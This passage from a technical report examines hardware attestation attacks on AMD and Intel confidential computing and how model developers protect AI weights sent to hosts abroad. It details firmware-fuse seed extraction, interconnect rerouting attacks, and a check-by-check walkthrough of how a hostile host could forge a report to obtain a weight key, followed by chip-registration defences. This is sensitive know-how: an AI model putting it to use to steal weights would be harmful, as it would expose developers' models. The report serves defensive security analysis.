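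AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021, without technical details. It could not repair the boot code, which is part of the silicon, and nothing in Milan stops a host from putting older firmware back on the flash chip, so the flaw remains exploitable on every Milan server for as long as the server exists. AMD instead stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the boot loader's security version. A host could still restore the old firmware and run its own code, but the boot code would give that code only the secret for the lowest version, and a broker with a sensible minimum version would refuse the resulting signatures. Shen and Qin agree that this was an effective response to the first flaw.

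The second failure removed that protection. The root seed is stored in the chip's fuses. Once the boot code has read them, a hardware latch blocks further reading until the machine loses power, and the researchers confirmed that the latch works. But a separate circuit writes the fuses. Motherboard makers use it to lock a processor to their firmware, and AMD had not stopped firmware from using it to write to the fuses that hold the seed or other secret settings.

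Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to get the seed. In one, they wrote a new trusted public key into the fuses through an undocumented feature. The boot code then accepted firmware that they had signed themselves and labelled with the highest possible version, and gave it the top of the hash chain, as had happened in the 2021 glitch attack. In the other, they altered the seed and worked out its original value from the effect on the derived keys. AMD had designed error checks that would have caught such changes, but had left them switched off.

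As in 2021, the seed let its holders sign reports for any firmware version. Shen and Qin also published working code, so a host no longer has to repeat the research.

The Berlin group's 2021 proposal to mix a hash of the firmware into the signing key would have defeated the first method but not the second. Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the seed's fuses or making error checks mandatory.

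The theft might also expose a key that isn't specific to the chip. Shen and Qin note that AMD issues a key called the VLEK to a whole cloud provider and uses a chip's own key to protect it on the way to each server. A host that was enrolled for a VLEK and held one Milan seed might therefore be able to unwrap the VLEK. Nobody has demonstrated this, but the possibility is another reason for a developer to accept only chip-specific keys.

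### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin told AMD about the boot-code flaw on 6 January 2026 and about the fuses on 8 April. AMD asked them not to disclose the boot-code flaw until 12 May, because it also affected Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which have no versioned key. AMD then issued a security brief that advised customers to secure the flash chip.

AMD's 29 April answer about the fuses relayed the view of an internal expert, who "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". The reason given was that an attacker must first exploit the boot-code flaw, which AMD had already disclosed, so the attack was a "chain attack".

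The dependency is real, but it's a poor reason to do nothing. AMD can't remove the boot-code flaw from Milan, so every Milan server meets the condition. AMD's remedy was to limit the attacker to the secret for an old version, and the open fuses let the attacker get around that limit. Asad and colleagues write that AMD patched the initial flaw. That is true of a machine running current firmware, but a hostile host chooses which firmware its machine runs. AMD may have had little to offer owners of chips it had already sold, but it could have warned customers that a recent security version in a Milan report no longer proves that the machine runs recent firmware.

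### Rerouting the secure processor's writes

A group at ETH Zurich found several ways to make AMD chips sign falsely, all through the wiring between the parts of a processor.

SEV-SNP keeps a list in main memory, the reverse map table, that records who owns each page. The hardware checks it on memory accesses and blocks the hypervisor from changing a protected virtual machine's pages. The secure processor fills in the table when the server starts. For each virtual machine, it also keeps a page in main memory with the measurement and the launch settings, such as whether the owner allowed debugging. The secure processor encrypts this page, and the reverse map table stops the hypervisor from altering it. If the table is wrong, the host can tamper with the data that the secure processor will later sign.

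Modern server processors consist of several pieces of silicon, which AMD connects with a network called the Infinity Fabric. This network carries every read and write to its destination. The BIOS and the hypervisor configure part of the routing, but SEV-SNP is designed to work without trusting either. XCA, the Zurich group's website on these "interconnect corruption attacks", identifies this conflict as the underlying problem. AMD designed the network for computers whose owners trust their BIOS and hypervisor, and the secure processor's firmware assumes that its writes arrive where it sent them.

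In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde exploited this during start-up. Their modified BIOS rerouted the secure processor's writes so that the initial contents of the reverse map table never reached main memory, but the secure processor still finished starting SEV-SNP normally. The hypervisor could then alter protected pages, which let the researchers forge reports and switch on debugging for a victim's virtual machine. Debugging lets the hypervisor read the virtual machine's memory.

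The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 100% success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some products based on Zen 5, its newest server design, but AMD also released fixed firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4. The company rated the severity 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality. That rating looks too low, since the researchers could read the victim's memory as well as change it.

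BreakFAST, which the group made public in May 2026, requires less of the attacker. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde needed control of only the hypervisor, which may ask the secure processor for routine services such as moving a page of a virtual machine's memory. They first changed the routing so that the page's address led to a control device inside the processor. When the secure processor carried out the request, it used its own high privileges to write the attacker's data to that device. Security researchers call a component in this position a confused deputy, because someone with fewer privileges induces it to misuse its own.

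Giersfeld and colleagues used that device to switch off the check that keeps graphics cards and other attached hardware out of protected memory. They could then use such hardware to change the secure processor's notes, forge reports and enable debugging. According to XCA's *BreakFAST*, the attack succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors the team tested. It took 1 to 25 milliseconds and required no knowledge of the victim's software.

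The most recent of these attacks, Mior, became public in November 2026. The team again rerouted the secure processor's writes during start-up, this time to the memory of a graphics card it controlled. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers used the card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them. The card could return the right values while the real table stayed unfinished. In one test, they enabled debugging on a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software.

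XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls its attack software-only, although it requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. The label is fair for a host that serves AI models, because its machines usually contain graphics cards already. The team tested one Zen 5 processor. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable, but had no machines of those generations whose BIOS it could change. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding was on during the tests and did not prevent either result.

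These attacks are part of a pattern, and more are likely. In 2025, an earlier attack from the same group, RMPocalypse, also corrupted the reverse map table during start-up. XCA describes another attack, Staleus, which makes the secure processor work on outdated memory contents. The fix for Fabricked did not remove Mior, which is a separate flaw.

The lack of a similar list for Intel is weak evidence that Intel's servers are safer. Schlüter and colleagues first considered both companies but chose AMD because Intel's checks on its internal network are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published much of its code, which made its mistakes easier to find.

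A host can also steal a secret while the attestation report stays accurate. Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, lets a hypervisor read values that a virtual machine left in the processor's caches. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine after changing that machine's software to pause at a convenient moment. The team says a real attacker could instead step through the victim's program. A weight key left in the caches would be just as exposed.

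### How a broker can demand the patch

For Fabricked, AMD published the lowest SEV-SNP firmware version that a verifier should accept, which is 29 on Zen 3, 28 on Zen 4 and 5 on Zen 5.

A Zen 4 host that stays on version 27 can run the attack and get a report with a false measurement. The secure processor signs the report with the key for version 27, because version 27 firmware receives no other secret. If the host relabels the report as version 28, the signature fails against AMD's certificate for that version. A broker that requires version 28 or later therefore refuses the report. The host can get a version 28 signature by installing version 28, but that firmware contains the fix, so the attack no longer works.

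The minimum forces a hostile host to update. Pinning would not, because a falsely signed report still comes from the enrolled chip.

On Zen 3, AMD also tells verifiers to check a particular mitigation bit in the report. The newest report format lists the mitigations that were active when the virtual machine started and those active now. Asad and colleagues explain that this lets verifiers distinguish a machine with an active fix from one that only runs newer firmware. The difference probably matters for Fabricked because hosts can load new SEV-SNP firmware into a running server, while the attack happens at start-up. The mitigation bits are not used to derive the signing key, so a broker can rely on them only if the version check has already shown that AMD's repaired firmware wrote them.

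The broker also has to learn the new minimum version in time. The Zurich group reported Fabricked in August 2025. AMD released the fixed firmware for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, but did not publish the bulletin listing the minimum versions until 14 April 2026. A broker that waited for the bulletin would have accepted vulnerable machines for four months after the fix was released. A broker that raised its minimum with each firmware release would have been safe much earlier, but it would have refused some hosts whose motherboard makers were slow to ship the update.

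BreakFAST took nearly as long to become public, from a report in September 2025 to publication in May 2026. AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attack appeared in the press, but AMD planned to send server makers the full platform update only in December. Some hosts can therefore truthfully say that their manufacturer has no BIOS update for them yet. A developer can wait for the update before sending such a host any weights.

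### Why the minimum fails on Milan

Someone with a Milan chip's root seed can forge a report for any firmware version, whatever the chip is running. They calculate the signing key for version 29, write 29 in the report, set the mitigation bit and sign. AMD's key server supplies a genuine certificate for that chip at that version. If the broker raises its minimum to 30, they calculate the key for 30. The forger controls every field meant to show whether a machine is patched, including the flags for fixes that AMD hasn't written yet.

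A broker can still refuse all Milan chips by rejecting the Milan intermediate certificate and accepting the others. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family to sign the certificates of individual chips. A forger who holds a Milan seed can lie about the processor model in the report, but can't produce a certificate signed with another family's key.

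A developer who refuses Milan chips loses access to servers that are only a few years old and that many hosts still run. That loss might be too great for an ordinary customer who trusts the provider's staff, but it is justified if the developer suspects the host, because the host could extract the seed remotely from its own machines. Pinning would keep out seeds copied from strangers' Milan chips, but not one that the host copied from an enrolled server.

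### Whether newer seeds could leak the same way

Shen and Qin extracted seeds only from Milan. Zen 4 and Zen 5 do not have the boot-code flaw, because AMD added a hash of the decrypted firmware to the signed header and the secure processor checks the firmware against it. The published attack therefore fails at its first step on those chips.

The paper does not establish whether the second step would work on Zen 4 or Zen 5. If firmware on those chips can also write to the seed's fuses, any other way of running code on the secure processor could lead to the seed. Researchers have reported such ways. In its May 2026 bulletin on BreakFAST, AMD (2026) warned that one of the flaws could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. Giersfeld and colleagues demonstrated false signing, not key theft, but AMD's description suggests that false signing might lead to key theft.

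AMD's bulletin SB-3033, published on 11 August 2026, covers flaws that could allow code execution on the secure processors of Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. Unlike the software-only attack on Milan, exploiting them requires physical access. AMD credits Muyan Shen, first author of the Milan paper, with reporting the flaws, and it released the server fixes in November and December 2025. The bulletin does not describe the method or mention report keys, and it gives no sign that Shen extracted one.

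It is still relevant to them, because Shen and Qin had to run code on the secure processor before they could access the fuses. On a machine without the fix, an intruder who can run code there could probably copy at least the secret for the firmware version in use. A broker could reject that secret by raising its minimum version, but only if AMD had raised the version number. On Milan, AMD did not raise the boot loader's version number with this fix. It tells verifiers to check a flag in the platform section of the report instead, but an attacker who has copied a signing key can set that flag.

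## How a host could turn a forged report into a weight key

A stolen platform key harms a model developer only if the developer's key broker accepts reports signed with it. Several developers and vendors have published designs for releasing weight keys, and in most of these designs the broker would accept such a report.

### What published designs check

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the broker requires only a valid attestation report. NVIDIA's broker also requires GPU evidence and checks the requester's identity. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to refuse a key whenever the evidence, the reference values or the policy don't match. Fortanix, which sells a product for this purpose, lists two conditions for release in *The On-Premises AI Dilemma*. The CPU and GPU must be genuine according to their makers' attestation services, and the software must match what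 the model provider approved.

These checks establish the type of chip and the software on it, but not which individual chip sent the request. The published checks of Phala's key service have the same gap. On Google's cloud, however, a forged Intel report would not be enough, because the service also requires a report signed by Google.

In September 2026 OPAQUE offered an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the manifest stores the release conditions alongside the model, and changing one measurement changes the decision on whether to release the key. A forged report that contains the right measurement would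 satisfy these conditions unless they also name individual chips.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* suggested giving each GPU a unique cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs and only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI presented this as a possible use of the technology, not as a system it was running.

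Google already sells a product that puts weights on customers' premises. With Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API, the customer buys a server and Google's software runs a Gemini model on it inside protected virtual machines. Under Google's *Installation requirements*, the customer provides the servers' service tags (Dell's serial codes), identifiers for the disk drives, and a hardware report. Google uses this information to set up software management and remote attestation, according to its *How it works*. Google may therefore be recording and checking the processors' identities, but its documentation doesn't say so. A service tag identifies the server's chassis, and the owner can change the processors inside.

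The designs also don't address physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which recommends confidential computing for the most dangerous models only if the TEE protects against physical attacks. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all decline to promise that protection, so a developer following RAND's advice with today's chips has to rely on whoever secures the building to provide it.

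### A forged release, check by check

Suppose a developer follows NVIDIA's sequence, runs the broker on its own premises, and accepts current Intel servers. The host has copied a platform key from an up-to-date Intel chip, as Chuang and colleagues did. The host also runs the approved image on a genuine server, as its contract requires, so customers get answers and the developer sees nothing unusual.

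An ordinary computer on the host's network now asks the broker for the weight key, and the broker replies with a nonce. The host generates a key pair and keeps the private half. It then writes a report that contains the approved measurement and a hash of the nonce and the public key. It signs the report with a quoting key that the stolen platform key has certified.

| Check | Why the forged report passes | What the broker could still have on record |
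|---|---|---|
| Requester's identity | The approved image can't contain secrets, so the host can supply whatever login the server uses | The host's own account, and the time of the request |
| Signature | The host signed the report with a key it made itself | The public half of that key |
| Certificate chain | Intel did certify the stolen key, and has had no reason to revoke it | The identity of the chip the key came from |
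| Security version | The key came from a chip with current firmware | The same version numbers a genuine, updated server would show |
| Measurement and debug setting | The host copied the approved values | Values identical to those of a real launch |
| GPU evidence | A genuine GPU in protected mode signed a report with the broker's nonce | The evidence of a real GPU, possibly one in the host's own racks |
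| Freshness and binding | The host used the new nonce and its own public key | The nonce and the public key, with no sign of who holds the private half |

The broker then encrypts the weight key to the public key in the report. The host decrypts the weight key with the matching private key, and can then decrypt the weights on any computer. No TEE is involved, except perhaps to obtain the GPU's signature.

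Only the chip identity could distinguish this release from an honest one. If the chip key came from a processor that was never in the data centre, the certificate identifies an unfamiliar chip, but the broker won't notice unless it has a list of expected chips to check against. If the host copied the chip key from the server it is supposed to be running, the chip identity is the expected one.

The broker may not even record the chip's identity. For a key release, NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* says to log the outcome, key ID, request ID and policy version, and for attestation, a pass or fail with the reason. It doesn't list chip identity for any component. NVIDIA forbids logging prompts, responses, weights and keys, but an attestation report contains none of these, so a developer could store every report whole. If Intel later revoked a chip's certificate,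 the developer could find out whether that chip had ever received a weight key. That wouldn't get the weights back, but the developer would know which model had been exposed and through which host.

A developer could also count key releases. An NVIDIA blog post describes attestation as typically a one-time event when the workload starts, so each release should correspond to a server starting up. In the example above, the broker has released the key twice for one server. However, the host controls when the server starts and is usually the one to explain why, so it could attribute the second release to a restart after a crash. Unexplained releases are worth investigating, but a log without any is only weak evidence that no one used a forged report.

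### What else the host needs

A weight key is useless without the encrypted weights, but a host normally has these because its server has to load them. In Google's product, the server downloads the model over the customer's internet connection, and the drives that store the virtual machines' data are in the customer's rack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow developers to keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, since nobody can read them without the key, and assume that an attacker controls that storage.

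The host can copy the encrypted files early and wait until it has a platform key. This works as long as the broker still releases the weight key for those files, so a developer that retires a model should also delete the model's weight key from the broker. Many systems also encrypt the weight key under another key that never leaves the broker. The server sends the encrypted weight key, and the broker returns it in usable form. This is good practice for other reasons, but it doesn't hinder a forger, who can send the same encrypted key.

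The approved measurement is even easier to get, since any report from the genuine server contains it. Phala's key service also requires developers to register their approved measurements on a blockchain, where anyone can read them. This helps customers who want to check the software.

The forged request also has to reach the broker. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, programs that the host runs outside the TEE carry messages between the TEE and the broker, so the host already has a connection to the broker. In NVIDIA's sequence, the model provider uploads its keys to an on-premises key service. If the host administers that service, it may not need to forge anything. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover.

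For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. This is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't separate a forged request from a real one that arrives in the same few minutes. Google requires a continuous connection. If its attestation signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. That would catch a host that unplugged the server and kept using it, but a host with a copied weight key could leave the server running and decrypt the weights elsewhere.

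Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe running the broker inside the TEE on the host's machine, which they say RAND's top two security levels effectively require. The weight key then never leaves protected memory, and there is no outside broker to deceive. But the developer would still check an attestation report before entrusting its model to that TEE, and the host could forge that report.

A host abroad usually has the files, the measurement and the connection because of the work the developer hired it to do. The developer wants the model in that country, perhaps because the customers' data must stay there. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names Singapore government agencies and the Japanese company KDDI among the early adopters of Gemini on their own premises. Nothing suggests that any of them would forge a report, but they show that weights already go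 to buildings abroad that the developer doesn't run. An outsider with a stolen platform key would have a much harder time, since they would first have to steal the encrypted files and then find an identity that the broker recognises.

GPU evidence is the only item the host doesn't get through its hosting contract, because a genuine GPU has to sign the broker's nonce. NVIDIA puts the signing key into the GPU during manufacture and says it never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host. Chuang and colleagues got around this requirement by relaying a report from a GPU in another computer. A host that serves large models has suitable GPUs of its own, so this check mostly stops people who have a stolen Intel key but no GPU.

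Developers can choose which models to expose to this risk. OpenAI says in its security approach for deployments in other countries that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments. Google's connected product currently supports only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a theft from it would not expose the company's strongest model.

### Where the platform key could come from

The host could buy a processor on the open market, as long as it is a type that the broker accepts. Google's published configuration specifies the Xeon Platinum 8592+, a fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chip, and Chuang and colleagues attacked chips of that generation. The host could extract the key without touching the developer's servers, and the certificate in the forged report would identify the purchased chip.

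The host could instead extract the key from a hosted chip after installation, while the developer is relying on that server. Using an interposer would require opening the machine and probably interrupting service, which guards, cameras or a seal on the case might reveal. On AMD's Milan processors, the host could extract the key remotely with the software method published in 2026. With either method, the forged report would identify a chip that the developer expects to see.

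A host may also have the machine to itself before anyone registers it. Under Google's installation steps, the customer buys the server, installs it, runs Google's validation program on it with full administrator rights, and sends Google the results before booking a technician's visit. The customer could have had the server for weeks by then. An interposer leaves no trace in the chip once removed, and copying a key doesn't change the chip, so a technician who looked for tampering could find none even though the customer already had the key.

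The last source is a key shared across a provider, such as AMD's VLEK. A report signed with a stolen VLEK would have a certificate that identifies the provider but not the individual chip, and the forger could write any chip identity into the report. Nobody has publicly extracted a VLEK.

### Taking the key from a genuine machine

A host can also read the secret from the memory of a genuine, approved server without forging a report, as Chuang and colleagues did to get Secret Network's master key. In that case, the broker's records are completely accurate.

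How exposed the weights are depends on where the server decrypts them. In one of two arrangements that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for GPUs with their own protected mode, the CPU's TEE receives the weight key, decrypts the weights, and encrypts them again for the GPU. The key and the weights are then both in the CPU's protected memory for a time. On most servers, that memory is in modules that an interposer can monitor. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* has the broker release the key into the confidential virtual machine, so its design has this exposure.

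As with a signing key, the attacker would have to observe the software while it uses the weight key or another secret that protects it. Nobody has shown this attack on the software that receives a weight key, and the developer who writes that software could add random values to make the attack harder.

In the other arrangement, only the GPU can obtain the key. The broker checks a report that the GPU signed, and the CPU passes along files it can't decrypt. This would remove the CPU from both routes, since a stolen Intel or AMD key couldn't produce the GPU's signature and the weight key would never enter the CPU's memory. The developer would depend on the GPU's own signing key and protections instead. NVIDIA's published design still uses both TEEs.

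### No known theft of weights

No theft of model weights using a forged attestation report, or by reading a protected server's memory, was publicly known by early December 2026. Researchers have demonstrated the main steps separately. They have used forged reports to obtain a film player's decryption keys and a blockchain's master secret, and Chuang and colleagues ran a front end for a language model without protection while it passed NVIDIA's attestation.

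The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would give the developer no reason to suspect a theft. But few developers have put valuable weights on premises they don't control, and a thief may have easier options, such as a bug in the loader or an employee with access to the original files.

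## Late 2025 to 2026: Registering chips and checking their identity

The interposer attacks of 2025 showed that a valid signature from a genuine chip means little unless the verifier also knows whose chip it is. Intel, Google and several smaller groups have since built or proposed ways to check this, and Apple already had a strict procedure for its own AI servers. In every case, someone records particular machines in advance, and the verifier checks that the machine that signed a report is in that record. The schemes differ mainly in who keeps the record and how closely they inspect machines before adding them.

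### How a verifier learns which chip signed

On Intel's servers, the verifier reads the identity from the platform key's certificate, which is normally sent with the report and contains two identifiers. The PPID stays the same through firmware updates. The PIID (Platform Instance Identity) identifies the whole server, however many processors it has. The server generates the PIID when it first starts, and the owner can replace the PIID by doing a factory reset.

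*Mind the Gap* (2026), an essay by Flashbots, the company behind much of BuilderNet, describes a third number, the PRID, which is permanent and unique to one processor. Intel signs a separate manifest that ties a server's PIID to the PRIDs of the processors inside it.

AMD's chip identifier, CHIP_ID, appears in both the attestation report and the certificate that AMD issues for the chip's own key, and the broker has to compare the two. Suppose an attacker has bought chip A and extracted its key, while the developer has enrolled chip B. The attacker writes B's identifier into a forged report, signs the report with A's key, and attaches A's genuine AMD certificate. A broker that verifies the signature but reads the identity only from the report finds a valid signature and an enrolled chip.

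If the broker compares the report with the certificate, it finds B's identifier in the report and A's in the certificate. It could also ask AMD for B's certificate, but the signature check would then fail because the attacker doesn't have B's key. Some brokers will receive the certificate from the machine itself. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that Google keeps AMD's chip-specific certificates on the virtual machine, so software there doesn't have to request them from AMD. This is harmless as long as the broker compares the identifiers.

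The trick doesn't work on Intel chips if the broker takes the identifier from the certificate. The attacker can't alter A's certificate, because Intel signed it, and B's certificate doesn't match a signature made with A's key.

Sakurai argues that a stolen key does not help an attacker defeat TEE Anchor, because the vendor's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. But on AMD chips, TEE Anchor reads the chip's identifier from the report, so the argument holds only if the ordinary verification step has already checked that identifier against the certificate.

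Each NVIDIA GPU signs with its own key and presents a device certificate for it. Google's documentation describes GPU attestation as a way to check the firmware version and look for known vulnerabilities. A broker could also record each GPU's certificate when it enrols a server and refuse all other GPUs. It would then reject a report borrowed from an unlisted GPU, such as the one relayed from another computer in the TEE.fail attack. The published endorsement schemes and registries cover only CPUs, so a developer would have to keep its own list of GPUs.

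### From inspection to revocation

No single document sets out the whole procedure, but the published designs, taken together, give these steps:

1. **List the processors before delivery.** In Intel's procedure, as Flashbots describes it, the owner collects the PRIDs of its machines while they are still in the supply chain. If a server arrives with other processors inside, they won't be on the list.
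2. **Inspect the machine.** Someone the key owner trusts opens the case, checks the parts against the order, and looks for anything between the processor and the memory modules.
3. **Reset it.** Sakurai suggests a factory reset at deployment, to clear platform information that someone could later use to forge reports. The reset gives an Intel server a new PIID. If an earlier holder had copied the platform key, the certificate for that key would still contain the old PIID, so it wouldn't match the new entry.
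4. **Read the identity.** The inspector starts their own software on the machine, gives it a new random number, and checks the resulting report and certificates back to the manufacturer's root.
5. **Sign the entry.** The key owner, or whoever vouches for the machine, signs a statement containing the identifier, or adds it to a list that brokers consult.
6. **Compare at each release.** The broker first runs its normal checks, then looks for the identifier among the signed entries. If it isn't there, the broker refuses the key.
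7. **Withdraw the entry.** The key owner does this when the machine is sold or retired, or when there is reason to think that someone has tampered with it.

Sources disagree about whether the reset also changes the PPID. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the PPID as resettable, but Sakurai, whose tool relies on the PPID, lists resettable identifiers as future work. Until Intel settles the point, the PIID is the safer identifier to record. AMD's fused secrets have no such reset, so a copy of a chip's root seed made before enrolment would still work afterwards.

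When reading a chip's identity, TEE Anchor checks only the Intel certificate, because it assumes that the organisation is collecting evidence on its own secure premises. In a host's data centre, the host could hand over a certificate from a different machine, since certificates aren't secret. An inspector there should get a fresh report from the server in front of them, preferably with its network cable unplugged.

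Enrolled machines need little upkeep. Sakurai chose to record the chip's identity instead of its signing key because the key changes with every firmware update, and each change would have required a new certificate. Repairs are harder to handle, since some give an Intel server a new PIID. According to Flashbots, the owner can use the manifest to check that the processors behind the new PIID are ones it had already listed.

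An organisation with its own list of enrolled chips can also remove a suspect machine the same day, without waiting for Intel or AMD to revoke the machine's certificate.

### How Apple admits a server

Apple runs part of its AI service, Private Cloud Compute, on servers it designs, and its procedure for admitting them is the strictest any company has described publicly. Apple lists each server's components and photographs them in high resolution before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch, according to a passage of its *Private Cloud Compute* quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches.

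According to Apple's published description of the provisioning system (2026), the next step is a set of checks that needs a quorum of several parties, so no single person can admit a server. An automated tool, which must itself be an approved version, runs five checks on each server, including comparing the server's software with a public log of approved releases. Only a server that passes all five gets a certificate, signed by an authority that Apple keeps offline. One session can cover thousands of servers. Customers' phones and computers send requests only to servers whose software is in the log, and they encrypt each request to the server's own identity.

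The certificate does the work of an entry in a list. An unlisted machine doesn't have one, whatever else it can prove about itself.

An independent examination commissioned by Apple found these controls effective over the year to April 2026. It did not test physical security at the three data-centre companies that house some of the servers. Apple instead reads those companies' own audit reports once a year. It therefore relies on them for physical security, much as a model developer relies on its host. But Apple owns the servers and knows what was inside each case when it sealed it.

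Arcium, which sells a different kind of encrypted computing, objects that the procedure shows how much trust the manufacturing and distribution process still requires. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a workshop paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the Flashbots essay, objects that outsiders can't verify the procedure themselves. Both points are correct and matter to Apple's users. They would matter less to a developer that enrolled its own servers, because the developer would be the one relying on the result.

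In June 2026 Apple announced that the service would also run on Google's cloud, where NVIDIA supplies the GPUs and Apple does not build the servers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware it uses, so nobody can quietly alter or delete an entry. For any component that could leak users' data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. InfoQ (2026) points out that a single compromised vendor, whether Intel, NVIDIA or Google, therefore can't break the chain of trust. It also states that no other cloud customer tracks a provider's hardware this closely, though an outsider would have difficulty knowing that. Apple's ledger is still the nearest public precedent for a model developer keeping its own list of the chips in another company's building.

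### Lists that the operator keeps

In 2025, Flashbots researchers suggested that cloud providers publish the PPIDs of their servers, an idea summarised in Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations*. By early 2026, Google had a working registry of its own machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer uses it. Google's tool checks the report's signature and nonce, takes the PPID from the certificate, and fetches the record for that PPID from a public Google storage address. The record gives the server's location and when Google last issued and verified its attestation certificates. If there is no record, the machine isn't known to be Google's.

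The tool also checks which virtual machine the report belongs to. When Google starts a protected virtual machine, it sets one field of the report to a hash of the customer's project number, the location and the machine's number. A customer can recompute the hash to tell its own machine's report from that of another machine on Google's cloud. Someone with a stolen platform key could put any value in that field but couldn't change the PPID.

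AMD's provider-wide key, the VLEK, gives similar information without a registry. AMD holds a secret seed for each registered cloud provider. The provider requests a VLEK for a particular machine by giving its CHIP_ID and firmware versions, and the machine then signs reports with the VLEK instead of its own key. The certificate names only the provider, so a VLEK may satisfy an ordinary cloud customer but cannot be used to pin a particular chip. Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation allows organisations other than cloud providers to apply.

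Intel first described its scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), in late 2025. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard dated 23 July, sets out the format. An endorsement is a signed statement that if the evidence contains a particular PIID, the machine belongs to a particular owner. The draft recommends giving the owner as a web domain, and allows only one machine per endorsement. The broker must know in advance whose signature to accept, because the draft doesn't say who may sign.

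Endorsements have no revocation list of their own, so an issuer limits the damage from an outdated one mainly by letting it expire. Bronk and colleagues advise short validity periods, with renewal whenever Intel replaces the machines' keys after a security flaw. But their tool defaults to five years, about as long as many servers stay in service, so an issuer who accepts the default gets almost no protection from expiry. The issuer could still revoke the certificate it signs endorsements with. If it used a separate signing certificate for each group of machines, it could cancel one group's endorsements without affecting the others.

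Intel has released software for this. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's support forum, Benny_Intel announced a first version that could only extract the identifiers. By July, according to the draft, Intel's open-source tools could also sign endorsements and check them against a report.

### Lists that anyone can keep

TEE Anchor is designed to let organisations such as a bank, a model developer or a group of companies also vouch for machines. The organisation acts as its own certificate authority. For each machine, it signs a certificate in the format that websites use, containing the chip identity and the type of TEE. The verifier checks the attestation report in the usual way, then checks the certificate and compares the chip identities in the two. It can also consult the organisation's published revocation list.

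Sakurai's tool uses the same commands for Intel, AMD and Arm chips, whereas POE supports only Intel's. The Arm part has run only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available. The scheme would suit a developer that runs its own key broker, because the verifier doesn't have to trust a new company or online service. The broker would trust the chip maker, as it does already, and the developer's own signature.

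The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which shares a name with the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, maintains one list for many companies. zkVerify (2025), which joined in December 2025, describes the list as a public, append-only registry that links hardware identities to verified physical locations. According to the alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website*, the registry is vendor-neutral and the alliance verifies hardware at several levels. Adding a machine takes a majority vote. This suits blockchain networks, whose participants don't trust each other and have no obvious authority to sign for everyone.

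### Relays and the TPM link

Checking chip identities is useful for key release even though the identities aren't secret. Some users of these registries object that the identities prove nothing, because a host could pass on genuine evidence from a listed machine while doing the work on another. But the broker encrypts the weight key to the public key in the report, so only the listed machine can decrypt it. To substitute its own public key, the host would have to run different software, which would change the measurement, or hold the listed chip's signing key.

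A similar attack can affect customers' encrypted connections to a running service. If two servers run identical software, a host can redirect a customer's connection to the server the customer didn't intend. Sakurai responds that this does harm only if the other server is open to physical attack, and that checking the chip's identity would exclude such a server.

Relays are a bigger problem when a verifier combines evidence from two devices, as with the borrowed GPU report. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design by Rezabek and colleagues, faces this problem because it adds a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores hashes of the software a computer loads at start-up and signs them on request. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers, which shows that the server belongs to the provider.

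The more demanding version is for a customer who rents an entire server and installs their own hypervisor:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the firmware, the hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM, and stores the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those results match an approved state.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its TDX report.
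4. The verifier sends a nonce, collects the TDX report and the virtual TPM's signed statement, and checks that the hash matches.
5. It also compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

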